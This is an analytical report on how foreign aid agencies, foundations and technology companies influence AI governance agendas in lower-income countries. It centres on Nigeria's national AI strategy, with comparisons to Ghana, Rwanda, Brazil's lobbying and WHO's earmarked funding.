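# How outside funders, cloud providers and AI companies influence AI safety governance in lower-income countries

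## Who supports AI oversight from abroad, and how support can become influence

AI oversight means deciding which artificial-intelligence systems a society will accept and on what terms, and checking how those systems behave once people depend on them. Officials write strategies and laws, researchers test models, auditors examine the software that a hospital or welfare office has bought, and journalists report what goes wrong. This work takes money, specialists and often a lot of computing power, or compute. Governments, universities and civil-society groups in lower-income countries (those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income) are usually short of all three, and many of them turn to foreign aid agencies, foundations and technology companies.

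Donors have long paid for public institutions in poorer countries, but with AI, some of the supporters also make or sell the systems that need overseeing. The help also comes early, while governments are still developing their rules. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, counted 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies in July 2025, none of them legally binding, while AI bills were pending in the Nigerian and Kenyan parliaments. Those who help a government at this stage can affect both what its rules cover and how strict they are.

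### Who pays and who receives

Development agencies, such as Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Germany's GIZ, are government bodies that spend their countries' aid budgets. Development banks lend to governments and sometimes pay for scrutiny of AI systems. The Inter-American Development Bank, for example, commissioned an audit of software that predicts which Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026, *Open Veins of AI Auditing*). Private foundations such as the Gates Foundation make grants. Cloud companies such as Microsoft rent out computing power, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models, and Google does both. These parties often work together. The AI4D Funders Collaborative, a partnership on "AI for development", includes the British, Canadian,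 German and Japanese governments' aid bodies, the Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

Support goes to the ministries that write strategies, the regulators that enforce rules, the universities that train specialists and run tests, and the civil-society groups and media that are supposed to monitor everyone else.

One funder may well support both a government and the people who scrutinise it. GIZ helps to develop data and AI governance in Africa, according to The Pan-African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*, and it also worked with Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, on thirteen assessments of AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. A donor that wants good regulation has grounds to fund both, because a ministry with no independent researchers to question it will probably regulate badly. The Canadian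 agency IDRC says in *Artificial Intelligence for Development* that it aims for a whole "responsible AI ecosystem". Between 2020 and 2025, it and Sweden's aid agency put 20 million Canadian dollars into a programme for Africa that supported three policy research hubs and three laboratories at public universities. The timeline of the wider programme, AI4D, also lists an index that gathered data on responsible AI in 138 countries. The drawback of funding both sides is that the donor can influence which subjects the ministry and its critics work on, even if they disagree about everything else.

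### How large the support is

Africa has 18% of the world's population but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to World Economic Forum figures cited by Bhattacharya (2026) in *Pushing Back from Big Tech* for the news site Rest of World. BCG's *Advancing Africa's Digital and AI Future Through Investment* gives the same share, while the MIT Kuo Sharper Center puts it at under 2%, which is compatible because both figures are upper limits. McKinsey found that the five largest African markets together had less capacity than France had in 2024. Data centres do much besides AI, so the share is only a rough guide to AI compute. Still, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have all drawn the same conclusion from it: their draft AI policies, released since January 2025, treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty.

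The funding is harder to count. The British government's annual review, FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), values its main programme in this field at £53 million up to March 2029, or £63.6 million with Canadian co-funding. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports that one American foundation announced more than $75 million in AI grants for 2025, spread over 149 grants in 13 countries. *Funding AI for Good* (2025) finds a total of about $410 million in 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements for "social good" AI. These sums can't be added together to estimate annual spending on AI oversight, because they cover different periods, may overlap, and mix money for building AI applications, such as advice for smallholder farmers, with money for policy research.

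The sums may also grow quickly. A post listed with the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites Nan Ransohoff's suggestion that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. This projection covers all charitable causes, but one per cent of the lower figure would be $370 million a year, close to the total across all 35 documents.

### How problems reach officials, and how others never do

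Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems officials take up. The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's study of the United States government, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three streams that run more or less independently. In the first, a condition that people have tolerated becomes a "problem" because an indicator, a crisis or a complaint draws attention to it. In the second, specialists develop and circulate proposals, often long before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of minister and the public mood. Occasionally the three come together and open what Kingdon called a "policy window", and somebody with a proposal ready attaches it to the problem of the moment.

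A foreign funder can contribute to at least the first two without pressuring anyone. It can pay for the index that shows a country's lack of AI rules, and it can employ the specialists who already have a draft written when a new minister asks for one.

*Two Faces of Power* (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argues that one side exercises power when it wins a vote, and also when it keeps debate to questions that do not threaten it, so that awkward questions never come to a vote. Suppose a foundation offers a ministry a laboratory for studying model risk, meaning harm that comes from what an AI model is capable of, such as deception or help with cyberattacks. Nobody offers money to study deployment risk, meaning harm that comes from how a system is used, such as a benefits algorithm that wrongly cuts families off. The ministry accepts the laboratory, and the benefits algorithm goes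 uninvestigated because the question never came up, without any official having decided against it.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed American and European experts about how industry influences AI policy in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, more often than advocacy (13) or industry's hold on academic research (10). These are informed opinions from early 2024 about a rich country, and what experts worry about may differ from what happens most. Arun (2024), in *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism*, raises a similar concern from India, where she watched Facebook's head of public policy go from a shared workspace with one assistant to a large team with its own office in Delhi within five years. She argues that companies cultivate elites and civil society and so shape the discussion from which regulators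 draw their priorities, though she mostly asserts that last step rather than demonstrating it.

### Six channels from support to influence

Support can affect an agenda in at least six ways.

- Choosing what to fund: the funder settles on a problem, a place or a language before anybody applies. The Canadian and Swedish programme supported one French-language and two English-language policy hubs, and none in Arabic or Portuguese.
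- Helping to draft: outsiders supply staff, structure or wording for a policy. Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's national AI strategy, according to The Pan-African Review.
- Training officials: the trainer supplies the concepts and examples, and sometimes the product on which people learn. A researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance told Rest of World that Anthropic's training deal with Rwanda lets somebody else absorb the company's cost of winning users.
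- Attaching conditions, or conditionality: support depends on the recipient doing something specified. A $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya stalled when the government would not commit to the computing purchases that the companies demanded.
- Creating dependence on supply: the recipient builds its work on something that only the supporter can keep providing. Several open-source African AI projects take grants from Meta and run on Google Cloud, and a cloud credit, unlike cash, buys nothing from a competitor.
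- Self-censorship by recipients: a university group whose grant is up for renewal leaves its funder's model out of a critical study, without anyone having asked it to.

Self-censorship is the hardest of these to document because it leaves no correspondence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work listing university employees' reluctance to challenge the status quo as one reason industry gains a hold over academic research. That finding is about universities in general and would need testing before being applied to Nairobi or Kigali.

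The same paper contains the fullest catalogue so far of how AI companies influence regulation in their own interest, with 27 mechanisms in five categories. The categories are direct influence on policy (lobbying, private meetings, political contributions), conflicting involvement (officials who move between government and industry), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public discourse. Birhane and colleagues built the list from research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, then used it to label 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found by searching for AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The team calls the study descriptive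 and does not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

The catalogue only partly fits lower-income countries. Its entry on funding research corresponds reasonably well to choosing what to fund, and its entry on governments that adopt an industry's framing corresponds reasonably well to training. But its entry on rule-making covers companies that take part without legal authority, whereas a ministry that wants help with a strategy normally invites its helpers. The catalogue also focuses on what companies and obliging governments do, and hardly mentions aid agencies and foundations, which pay for much of the work in Africa.

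### Plain lobbying: the case of Brazil

A lobbyist asks an official for a decision, whereas a supporter gives the official something that would otherwise be missing and may ask for nothing in return. The two roles can overlap, but Brazil, an upper-middle-income country with a large AI bill before its Congress, provides a well-documented example of lobbying without support. Reporters at the Brazilian news organisation Núcleo identified 75 government-relations staff working for 15 technology companies in the country, in an investigation published as Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025).

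The AI bill would increase companies' liability and set stricter rules for systems that may affect fundamental rights. For Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules*, journalists used a freedom-of-information request to obtain access records from the lower house. Between 20 May and October 2025, lobbyists from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI visited at least 83 times, and 15 members of the commission on the bill received them. On 2 September one member, Vitor Lippi, argued in a hearing for lighter rules and met OpenAI's head of policy for Latin America on the same day. Lippi replied that the meeting took place at 5:30 p.m., after the hearing, and that his view was much older than the visit. Two other lawmakers also denied any influence. (A grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported the investigation, so the watchdogs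 had a funder too.)

The lobbying of 2025 is well documented, but its effect on the AI bill is less clear. The Pan-African Review's essay states that lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google in 2025 led the government to take content-recommendation algorithms off the bill's high-risk list. The essay gives no source, and the date is doubtful. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, and the Pulitzer Center reported at the time that private-sector lobbying had already led to several revisions. In the lower house, the commission's report was still unpublished at the end of 2025. If companies did get the algorithms off the list, they more likely did so in the Senate in 2024.

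Aos Fatos has much better evidence about a different law, on protecting children online, because specific changes to the text can be identified. Jadyel Alencar, the lawmaker responsible for the official report on that bill, met three Google lobbyists in June 2025. He later accepted suggestions from Google and Meta, and removed or altered passages on the platforms' duty of care. Congress approved those changes.

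### Earmarked money at the World Health Organization

This problem is older in global health, where there is data on it. The World Health Organization (WHO) is funded mainly by dues from member states, which it can spend on its own priorities, and by voluntary contributions from governments and foundations, which earmark most of that money for a particular disease, region or programme. Earmarked contributions made up 78.1% of WHO's total revenue between 2014 and 2023, and 86.8% in 2020, according to Devex's *Who's funding the World Health Organization?*.

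More recent figures cover only the core budget, which excludes emergency appeals and polio work. In WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), the Director-General said 60% of that budget relies on highly earmarked contributions. According to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*, member states have since raised their dues to cover 40% of the core budget in 2026–27, up from 16% at the start of the decade, with a goal of 50% by 2030.

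WHO's leaders think earmarking changes what the organization does. In 2022 they complained of an "ongoing misalignment between organizational priorities and the ability to finance them", quoted in Health Policy Watch's *WHO Member-states Greenlight $6.83b Budget for 2024-25; Countries Demand More Transparency*. In a May 2025 WHO update, the Director-General added that slower payment of dues had increased the reliance on earmarked money and made allocation harder. The People's Health Movement, a campaigning network, pointed out that funds still flowed towards disease-specific and health-systems programmes while two of WHO's technical priorities could expect only minimal voluntary contributions. Both have an interest in making these criticisms, since WHO would like money without conditions and the campaigners distrust donors. But WHO's member states approve a budget before most of the voluntary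 money comes in, so an outsider can compare what they agreed on with what the donors paid for. The comparison shows that donors affected what WHO could afford, but the budget figures are not enough to establish whether donors also changed what it set out to do.

A government writing its first AI strategy almost never has an earlier list of priorities to compare it with, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

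### What counts as evidence of influence

A supporter has influenced an agenda if the agenda would have been different without the support. Regulatory capture, as Wei and colleagues define it, also requires a policy outcome against the public interest. Influence can do good. For example, an outside engineer may show a regulator how a model fails, and a foundation may pay to examine a public algorithm that a minister would rather leave alone.

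Successive drafts are the best evidence of influence because they show which passages changed after a supporter became involved. Brazil's children's law is the model for this kind of comparison. Timing is weaker evidence, because a lawmaker who meets a lobbyist on the day of a speech may have taken instruction from the lobbyist or may just as easily have already agreed with him. Shared text can also mislead, since two documents may both copy from a third, or one may borrow the other's phrases without the substance. Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's continental AI strategy shares some language with the European Union's AI Act but sorts risks quite differently, with categories for environmental harm and for threats to African values. Interviews can reveal motives and discarded options, but recipients have reason to understate a funder's role, and funders may have reason to exaggerate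 it.

Comparing countries is the closest we can get to knowing what a government would have written without outside help. If two similar governments wrote strategies in the same year, one with a company's help and one without, the differences may reflect the company's influence. Similarities are harder to interpret. Ndaka's *AI – Ready?* found that the strategies of Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda all put economic growth and innovation first, and mention ethics often but don't develop it. Ndaka may be right to blame global discourses that carry the concerns of richer countries, but ministers in all three countries could also have wanted growth for their own reasons, and we can't distinguish between these explanations by reading only the finished strategies.

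A funder's presence doesn't prove influence by itself. Funders pick governments that already share their interests, and a ministry may take the money for something it had planned anyway, or take it and ignore the advice. Influence is also possible when the record shows no sign of it, because power can be used, as Bachrach and Baratz argued, to keep questions from ever reaching a vote. Showing that support kept a subject off the agenda requires some evidence that the subject had been under consideration, such as a submission to a consultation, a paragraph in an early draft, or a budget line that was later removed.

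## National AI strategies written with foreign help in Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for using artificial intelligence and handling its risks. It is rarely binding, but it is often the first document in which a government commits to addressing a list of problems. The drafting of Nigeria's strategy is much better documented than that of Ghana's or Rwanda's. The ministry responsible named the backers of the drafting workshop, released a rough draft four months later, and eventually published a finished version listing 151 contributors.

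### Who backed Nigeria's strategy, and who wrote it

Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (FMCIDE) began publicising plans for a national AI strategy around August 2023, according to Oluka's *Minister Bosun Tijani Leads 120 Delegates to National AI Strategy Workshop* (2024). Drafting started at a workshop in Abuja from 15 to 18 April 2024, attended by more than 120 researchers, company staff and members of civil-society groups. FMCIDE's *Dr. Tijani Wraps Up Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop* (2024) lists eleven organisations that supported the event. Five were Nigerian, and the other six were Google, Meta, Microsoft, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP).

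The Pan-African Review was right that the three American companies supported the drafting, at least in that they supported the workshop that produced the first draft. But the ministry didn't specify in its notice what kind of support they gave or list any amounts. The support could have been anything from paying for hotel rooms to writing paragraphs.

Press reports about the money can mislead. Inside Business' *Nigeria's AI Strategy Receives $3.5m Seed Funding* describes two sums, neither of which was for writing the strategy. It reports that 21st Century Technologies, a company, put $2 million into a pilot computing project, and that the other $1.5 million was for the AI Collective, a network of AI practitioners that the minister, Bosun Tijani, had just announced.

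Nigerians seem to have done most of the writing. In the draft, FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the ministry thanks five bodies by name, all Nigerian, beginning with Lagos Business School and Data Science Nigeria, which trains AI specialists and supports start-ups. The finished version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), comes from the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a state research body. It credits Tijani with the "conceptualisation" and the centre's director, Olubunmi Ajala, with the "modelling". Its list of contributors has nine entries for Data Science Nigeria, whose founder is listed twice.

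That list also shows the companies' presence better than the list of sponsors does. Huawei has seven entries, the most of any technology multinational, but is not among the workshop's declared supporters. Microsoft and Meta have five each, Amazon has three and Google has two. Together, the five companies account for about one contributor in seven. Universities have roughly 50 entries. The list doesn't show what each person contributed, so someone who attended one session looks the same as someone who wrote a chapter.

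The draft that the ministry released for public comment in August 2024 was unfinished. The foreword was blank, and the implementation plan had headings for governance, milestones, monitoring and funding but no text under them. RegTech Africa's *National AI Strategy Draft* criticised the draft for an unclear purpose, for not explaining how the government would allocate resources, and for weak privacy provisions. Public feedback and expert review continued until January 2025, according to the OECD's entry on the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). Tijani launched the strategy in April 2025, and the ministry published it on 19 September 2025 as a "living document" covering 2025 to 2029, as Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence* records.

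The consultation may have changed the strategy, but it doesn't seem to have prompted the drafters to look for new evidence. Nearly all the later web sources in the published version's bibliography still carry an access date of 13 June 2024, two months after the workshop and before the public had seen any version. On funding, Balogun reports in the newspaper BusinessDay that a 2025 review of African AI policy praised Nigeria's implementation but found it short of committed financing.

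### What the drafters borrowed

Tijani described the result as "a distinctly Nigerian approach" in a speech that The Guardian Nigeria reported in April 2025. The August 2024 draft gives a more mixed picture because it openly states where its ideas came from.

One source for Nigeria's strategy was *AI Sprinters*, a Google report that advises developing countries on how to benefit from AI. It recommends adopting cloud-first policies everywhere, teaching AI skills, modernising national data systems, and passing regulation that enables AI. The drafters wrote that these considerations "guide the Nigerian AI strategy", which is an unusually direct acknowledgement of a company's influence for a government document. Google sells cloud services and supported the workshop.

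Still, most of Google's advice is standard. The same draft cites the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on the need for digital infrastructure and a digitally competent workforce, and almost any AI strategy would cover skills and data. The chapters on those subjects are therefore poor evidence of Google's influence. The cloud-first recommendation is a better test because Google has a commercial interest in it and the IMF does not. If a cloud-first commitment entered Nigerian policy only after the workshop, that would be some evidence that Google influenced the policy.

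Google was also one adviser among many. The drafters took a template for a "minimum viable" strategy from the World Economic Forum, a method for assessing a country's readiness from UNESCO, and a six-part model from the consultancy BCG, which had sorted about 50 national strategies into three types of ambition. They cited The Future Society, a non-profit that had helped with three national AI strategies between 2020 and 2022, as proof that broad consultation works. They also quoted an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. PwC repeats the figure in *AI in Nigeria*, a white paper that opens with a message from Tijani.

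The chapter on risk draws almost entirely on foreign sources. It recommends the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It then adds risks from lists by PwC, KPMG and McKinsey, for a total of 25 factors, and plots them by probability and impact. The factors range from job displacement and privacy to an AI arms race and "existential risks".

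But the draft's countermeasures are based on a different and much shorter list of six risks. Four are reasons the strategy might fail: too little funding, too few skilled workers, slow adoption by the private sector, and technology that changes too quickly. The other two are data breaches and "ethical concerns". Only ethical concerns are rated "extreme", but the draft describes them as public distrust in AI because of bias and privacy violations. This seems to treat bias as a cause of distrust rather than as a harm to, for example, a person refused a loan by a biased system.

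The corporate sponsors, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are not clearly to blame for this, because the draft also proposes measures that no AI company would need to ask for, including an independent AI regulator, an ethics assessment of projects before deployment, and a national framework for managing safety and security risks.

The workshop had a group on "AI Safety and Regulations", according to the news site Newmail. A diagram in the draft shows it as one of eight groups, but the accompanying explanation of how the strategy took up each group's goals covers only the other seven. This omission could be a small sign that safety was kept off the agenda. It could equally be carelessness, since the draft has two figures numbered 9 and at one point calls its fourth pillar the third. The draft also proposes a regulator and a risk framework, so it seems unlikely that anyone was systematically removing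 safety from it.

### Funders behind both the ministry and civil society

After backing the government's drafting process, Luminate committed $1.5 million over three years to the organisations that run the AI Collective, a civil-society network that discusses AI governance. *Nigeria set to launch another $1.5 million AI support fund* (Nairametrics, 2024) names these organisations as Data Science Nigeria, Lagos Business School and the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID). According to ITWeb Africa, the three manage the network with two state agencies. The ministry helped to organise the network's launch.

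The two sides overlap in people as well as money. Lagos Business School and Data Science Nigeria, the first two bodies that the ministry thanked in the draft, are also two of the Collective's three managers. When the strategy's second anniversary came round, the head of Data Science Nigeria, Olubayo Adekanmbi, led the content of the official review, NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years* (2026). In his preface he praises the Collective, which he helps to coordinate, for turning the strategy into "a living national agenda". (The review is fairly candid about cause and effect, however. Both Adekanmbi and Tijani warn readers not to credit the strategy with everything in it.)

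CJID is in the most delicate position because it coordinates the Collective's work on governance with other civil-society and media groups. One of the Collective's objectives, according to the Nigerian radio station Sobi FM, is to engage policymakers to craft "AI-friendly regulations". As a journalism centre, CJID may therefore find it awkward to report that the regulations are too lenient. But it also planned to use the grant for a media fellowship on AI, and the 2026 review mentions journalists who have trained as AI accountability fellows. Without the grant, there might well be fewer reporters able to write such a story. There's no record of Luminate or the ministry discouraging a story.

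The foundations' statements don't suggest that they wanted weak rules. Brandpower's *Luminate supports Nigeria’s AI Collective with $1.5m* reports that at the Collective's launch, which the Ford and MacArthur foundations supported, a MacArthur representative argued that AI is too consequential for companies to set the ethical frameworks. Luminate did want to have an effect, and said it looked forward to seeing how the strategy process would shape Nigeria's approach to AI.

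The relationship between funder and minister also began long before the strategy. Tijani said at the workshop's closing dinner that half a million dollars connected with Stephen King had funded CcHUB, Tijani's technology hub in Lagos, in 2010. King was Luminate's chief executive when it backed the Collective. This may have been 14 years of influence, or King may have found an entrepreneur whose ideas he liked and who later became a minister with the same ideas. The public record doesn't show which, and both could be partly true.

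Like Luminate, the Gates Foundation funds both sides. In November 2024 it committed $99,820 to Data Science Nigeria for a 12-month project to develop an AI governance and policy framework, according to the grant record, Gates Foundation's *Data Science Nigeria* (2024). The framework's stated purpose was to encourage governments and businesses to support local AI innovations, so the foundation had settled the framework's direction before anybody wrote it. Digital Watch's *Nigeria launches AI Scaling Hub with Gates Foundation* describes how the foundation also backs the ministry's AI Scaling Hub, which promotes the wide use of proven AI tools. Lagos Business School takes part in the hub too.

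Google gave Data Science Nigeria ₦2.8 billion, according to Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria gets ₦2.8 billion Google grant to advance AI*. The grant came after the August 2024 draft, so it can't explain the draft's contents, although hoping to win a grant may affect an organisation's behaviour as much as having received one.

Data Science Nigeria is therefore linked to most of the outside money. It helped to write the strategy, has received grants from Luminate, Gates and Google, and co-manages the University of Lagos's education hub under the Canadian and Swedish research programme. This may be because it is very good at its work and Nigeria has few alternatives. But a critic who wants to question the strategy, its funders or its results will repeatedly encounter the same organisation.

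### Training the people who make and enforce the rules

Part of Google's grant pays for a "Government AI Campus" that teaches AI policy to officials. According to the 2026 review, Microsoft and Data Science Nigeria also ran a specialised course in AI governance for the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. The commission enforces the country's privacy law, which applies to technology companies, so it may one day have to investigate Microsoft.

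This training could do a lot of good. A regulator who has never seen how a cloud service handles personal data will struggle to regulate one, and Microsoft employs people who know how it's done. The risk is mostly in what a company would leave out. A supplier's course is unlikely to spend much time on how to stop using that supplier, or on when a government should decide against using AI. Comparing the syllabuses with those of courses from public bodies would show whether these topics are missing. Nigeria has several such courses. UNESCO has trained Nigerian civil servants in AI, and GIZ has run a programme there on inclusive AI governance.

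The review claims that AI skills programmes have reached more than 700,000 Nigerians, and it credits Microsoft with 350,000 of them. Most of these people will never write a regulation, but they will have learned about AI from a company that sells it. The African Union Commission's 2026 agreement with Google extends this kind of training to the continental level, and Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic also includes training.

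GIZ also reaches officials through the examples they consult. Its FAIR Forward programme developed the *AI Playbook* (2025) with a network of African and Asian policymakers. The playbook offers policy tips and snapshots of seven countries, including Ghana and Rwanda, where GIZ had supported AI policymaking.

### Ghana and Rwanda

The main source on Ghana and Rwanda is a study by Kwarkye, who examined which AI policies the two countries had and how they developed them. In a summary for University College Dublin, he concludes that making AI policy is deeply political and that power, institutional interests and competing visions of the future affect the rules. He doesn't present either government as a passive recipient of foreign ideas.

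Rwanda's policy came out of consultations with local and foreign bodies. The Point's *AI policies in Africa*, a reprint of Kwarkye's summary in a Gambian newspaper, names the Rwandan ICT ministry and space agency, The Future Society and GIZ's FAIR Forward. Kwarkye judges that the policy fits Rwanda's own goals of digital transformation, economic diversification and social development, and that it also contains "international best practices" such as data protection and ethical AI. The Nigerian draft has a similar mix of domestic aims and international methods. The consultations don't establish that the foreign advisers supplied the methods in Rwanda's policy, since Rwandan officials could have learned about them independently.

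According to the same summary, Ghana's communications ministry held workshops with start-ups, academics, telecom companies and public institutions, which led to a strategy for 2023 to 2033. The Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* adds that GIZ and UN bodies supported both the consultation and the formulation of the strategy, as they had in Kenya. A list of participants can therefore miss foreign influence, since everyone on it can be Ghanaian even when a German agency helped to arrange the meeting.

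Kwarkye published the full study in 2025 under a title that begins with a quotation, "We know what we are doing", which sounds like a policymaker's reply to the suggestion that outsiders are in charge. If so, the reply deserves to be taken seriously, since officials in Accra and Kigali know their own reasons better than foreign researchers do. But a ministry may know what it is doing and still be choosing among options that its advisers presented.

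The critics have no better evidence. ICTworks' *How African Governments Can Create Effective Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2025) warns that current policies in Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda may mainly serve large technology companies. But it summarizes an analysis of published strategies, so it has the same weakness as Ndaka's study of those three countries.

### Thirteen strategies compared

If foreign partners weaken attention to safety, then strategies with more foreign help might have less to say about it. The closest thing to data on this comes from Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, who assessed how African governments weigh AI's opportunities against its risks. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten governments and the African Union, issued between 2023 and 2026, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries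 and the Union. (Their introduction mentions twelve countries, but the methods section and the table have thirteen.)

The paper rated each strategy on four measures. "Tone" could be enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious. "Development emphasis" was how far the strategy presents AI as a source of growth and better public services. "Safety" was how prominent ethical, governance and risk concerns are, and "framework depth" was how specific the strategy is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. The paper also distinguished "proximate" safety, which covers harms from existing systems, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" safety, which covers longer-term problems, such as the concentration of power or advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals.

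All 14 strategies were rated high for development emphasis, but their safety ratings varied. Nigeria and Morocco were rated high; Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the African Union medium-high; South Africa medium; and Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia low. When governments discussed safety, they nearly always meant proximate harms. Development was almost as dominant in the speeches and statements, with Morocco the only exception.

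The ratings can be set beside the outside supporters identified so far:

| Country | Safety rating of the strategy | Safety rating of speeches and statements | Known outside supporters or advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Luminate, UNESCO, UNDP |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | GIZ, UN bodies |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | GIZ, The Future Society |
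| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | GIZ, UN bodies |

Nigeria, with three American technology companies among its sponsors, has one of the two highest safety ratings. A critic of corporate influence would expect the opposite, though the pattern is weak. Foreign help may be part of the reason for the high rating. Iluobe and Selvan single out Nigeria's formal risk assessment and risk categories, which were already in the August 2024 draft and came largely from NIST and the consultancies.

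In Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda, the written strategy scores higher on safety than the government's speeches. This may be because outside advisers added safety material that ministers don't much care about. It may also be because strategies everywhere are more comprehensive than speeches and, as Iluobe and Selvan caution, tend towards aspirational language. Ethiopia has the largest gap, with a medium-high score for its strategy and a low score for its speeches.

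This evidence cannot show whether foreign help affected the ratings. Four countries are too few, and a proper comparison would require knowing who helped with the six low-rated strategies. Donors may also have worked with governments that were already interested in safety. Language fits the ratings about as well as foreign help does. In five of the six low-rated countries, French or Arabic is an official language and English is not. That might reflect different policy traditions or what two authors writing in English found easiest to assess. They acknowledge that language and translation problems kept some statements out of the sample.

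The ratings are rough. Iluobe and Selvan relied on reading and judgement because they had too few documents for automated text analysis, which is reasonable. But they don't explain what separates "medium" from "medium-high", or report whether independent readers would agree. Their text and table also don't always match. They place Nigeria in an intermediate group with Ghana and Rwanda in the text, but at the top in the table. They describe Ethiopia as one of the countries that focus much more heavily on adoption, yet the table gives its strategy the same safety rating as Kenya's, which they commend. Two of the four measures hardly vary, since every strategy is "high" on development and all but Mauritania's are "substantive" in depth.

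The ratings also assess only the text of the strategies. Iluobe and Selvan think the safety language in these strategies probably exceeds what the institutions can deliver, citing a 2025 collection of case studies on African AI policy by Diallo and colleagues. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024) make the related criticism that many African governance measures emerge without enough thought about whether they are feasible or suit local conditions. A strategy could therefore get a high safety rating because its drafters copied a good framework.

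### Did governments need persuading to put growth first?

The simplest explanation for the emphasis on growth is that these governments wanted it. Poorer countries have urgent needs in health, schooling and electricity, and a minister who promised to study AI risk before raising incomes would soon lose office. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* links AI policy to a desire across the continent to use technology for development.

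In Nigeria the order of events supports this. The government made AI one of eight pillars of its digital economy policy for 2020 to 2030, and the ministry's plan of October 2023, with "collective prosperity" in its title, already treated AI as a priority technology and called for a strategy. Google, Meta and Microsoft attended the workshop six months later, so the idea that AI should make Nigeria richer can hardly have started there. The three companies' support also didn't stop the government from criticising dependence on American firms in a later draft policy.

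Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarce resources explain some, but not all, of the neglect of safety. They point out that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already present in Africa, so dealing with them can't wait. They also argue that large technology companies help determine which issues governments prioritise. The first point gives governments a good reason to care more about safety, but it doesn't explain why they neglect it. The second relies on other people's research into the power of technology companies, because Iluobe and Selvan didn't record who helped write any of the strategies.

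So foreign support probably did little to make growth the goal. Its influence on the choice of tools is much easier to document, from NIST's risk functions to Google's list of recommendations. It may matter even more after publication, because a strategy with dozens of promises and no budget lets funders choose which ones to support, and they favour training. The 2026 review's table of contents has 17 entries under skills and training, several of them with Google, Microsoft, GIZ or UNESCO as a partner. It also lists a draft code of practice and new data-protection guidance, but not the independent AI regulator that the 2024 draft proposed. Funders may not be the reason, since a regulator normally needs legislation. According to The Unknown Nigeria Blog's *Nigeria Moves To Formalise AI Governance With National Strategy* (2026), an anonymous and therefore weak source, Tijani was still preparing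 to send the strategy to the National Assembly in March 2026.

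## African AI safety research paid for from abroad, and who decides what counts as a safety risk

Nigeria's AI strategy takes its list of risks almost entirely from foreign sources. African researchers are now producing their own accounts of AI's risks, but the identifiable money for that work also comes mostly from abroad, and the funders disagree about what the main dangers are. Aid agencies tend to pay for research on harms that are already common, such as disinformation and online abuse of women. A smaller group of funders, who worry about global catastrophes, pay for research on what the most advanced models might do.

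### Grants from aid agencies and from catastrophe funders

Much of the newer aid money stems from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain, Canada, the United States and other partners pledged £80 million there for a programme on AI and development in sub-Saharan Africa (Okolo, 2026, *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*). One aim was to help at least ten countries draft AI laws. Okolo found few public updates on the programme since then. The pledge may not cover the same projects as the £53 million British programme described earlier.

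Part of the British and Canadian money supports the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened in late September 2025 with a three-year plan. The University of Cape Town's *About the Hub* names Canada's IDRC and Britain's FCDO as the funders and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, as the university's partner. According to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, the hub is the twelfth laboratory in the programme's African network and the first devoted to policy and governance. The announcements don't give the hub's budget.

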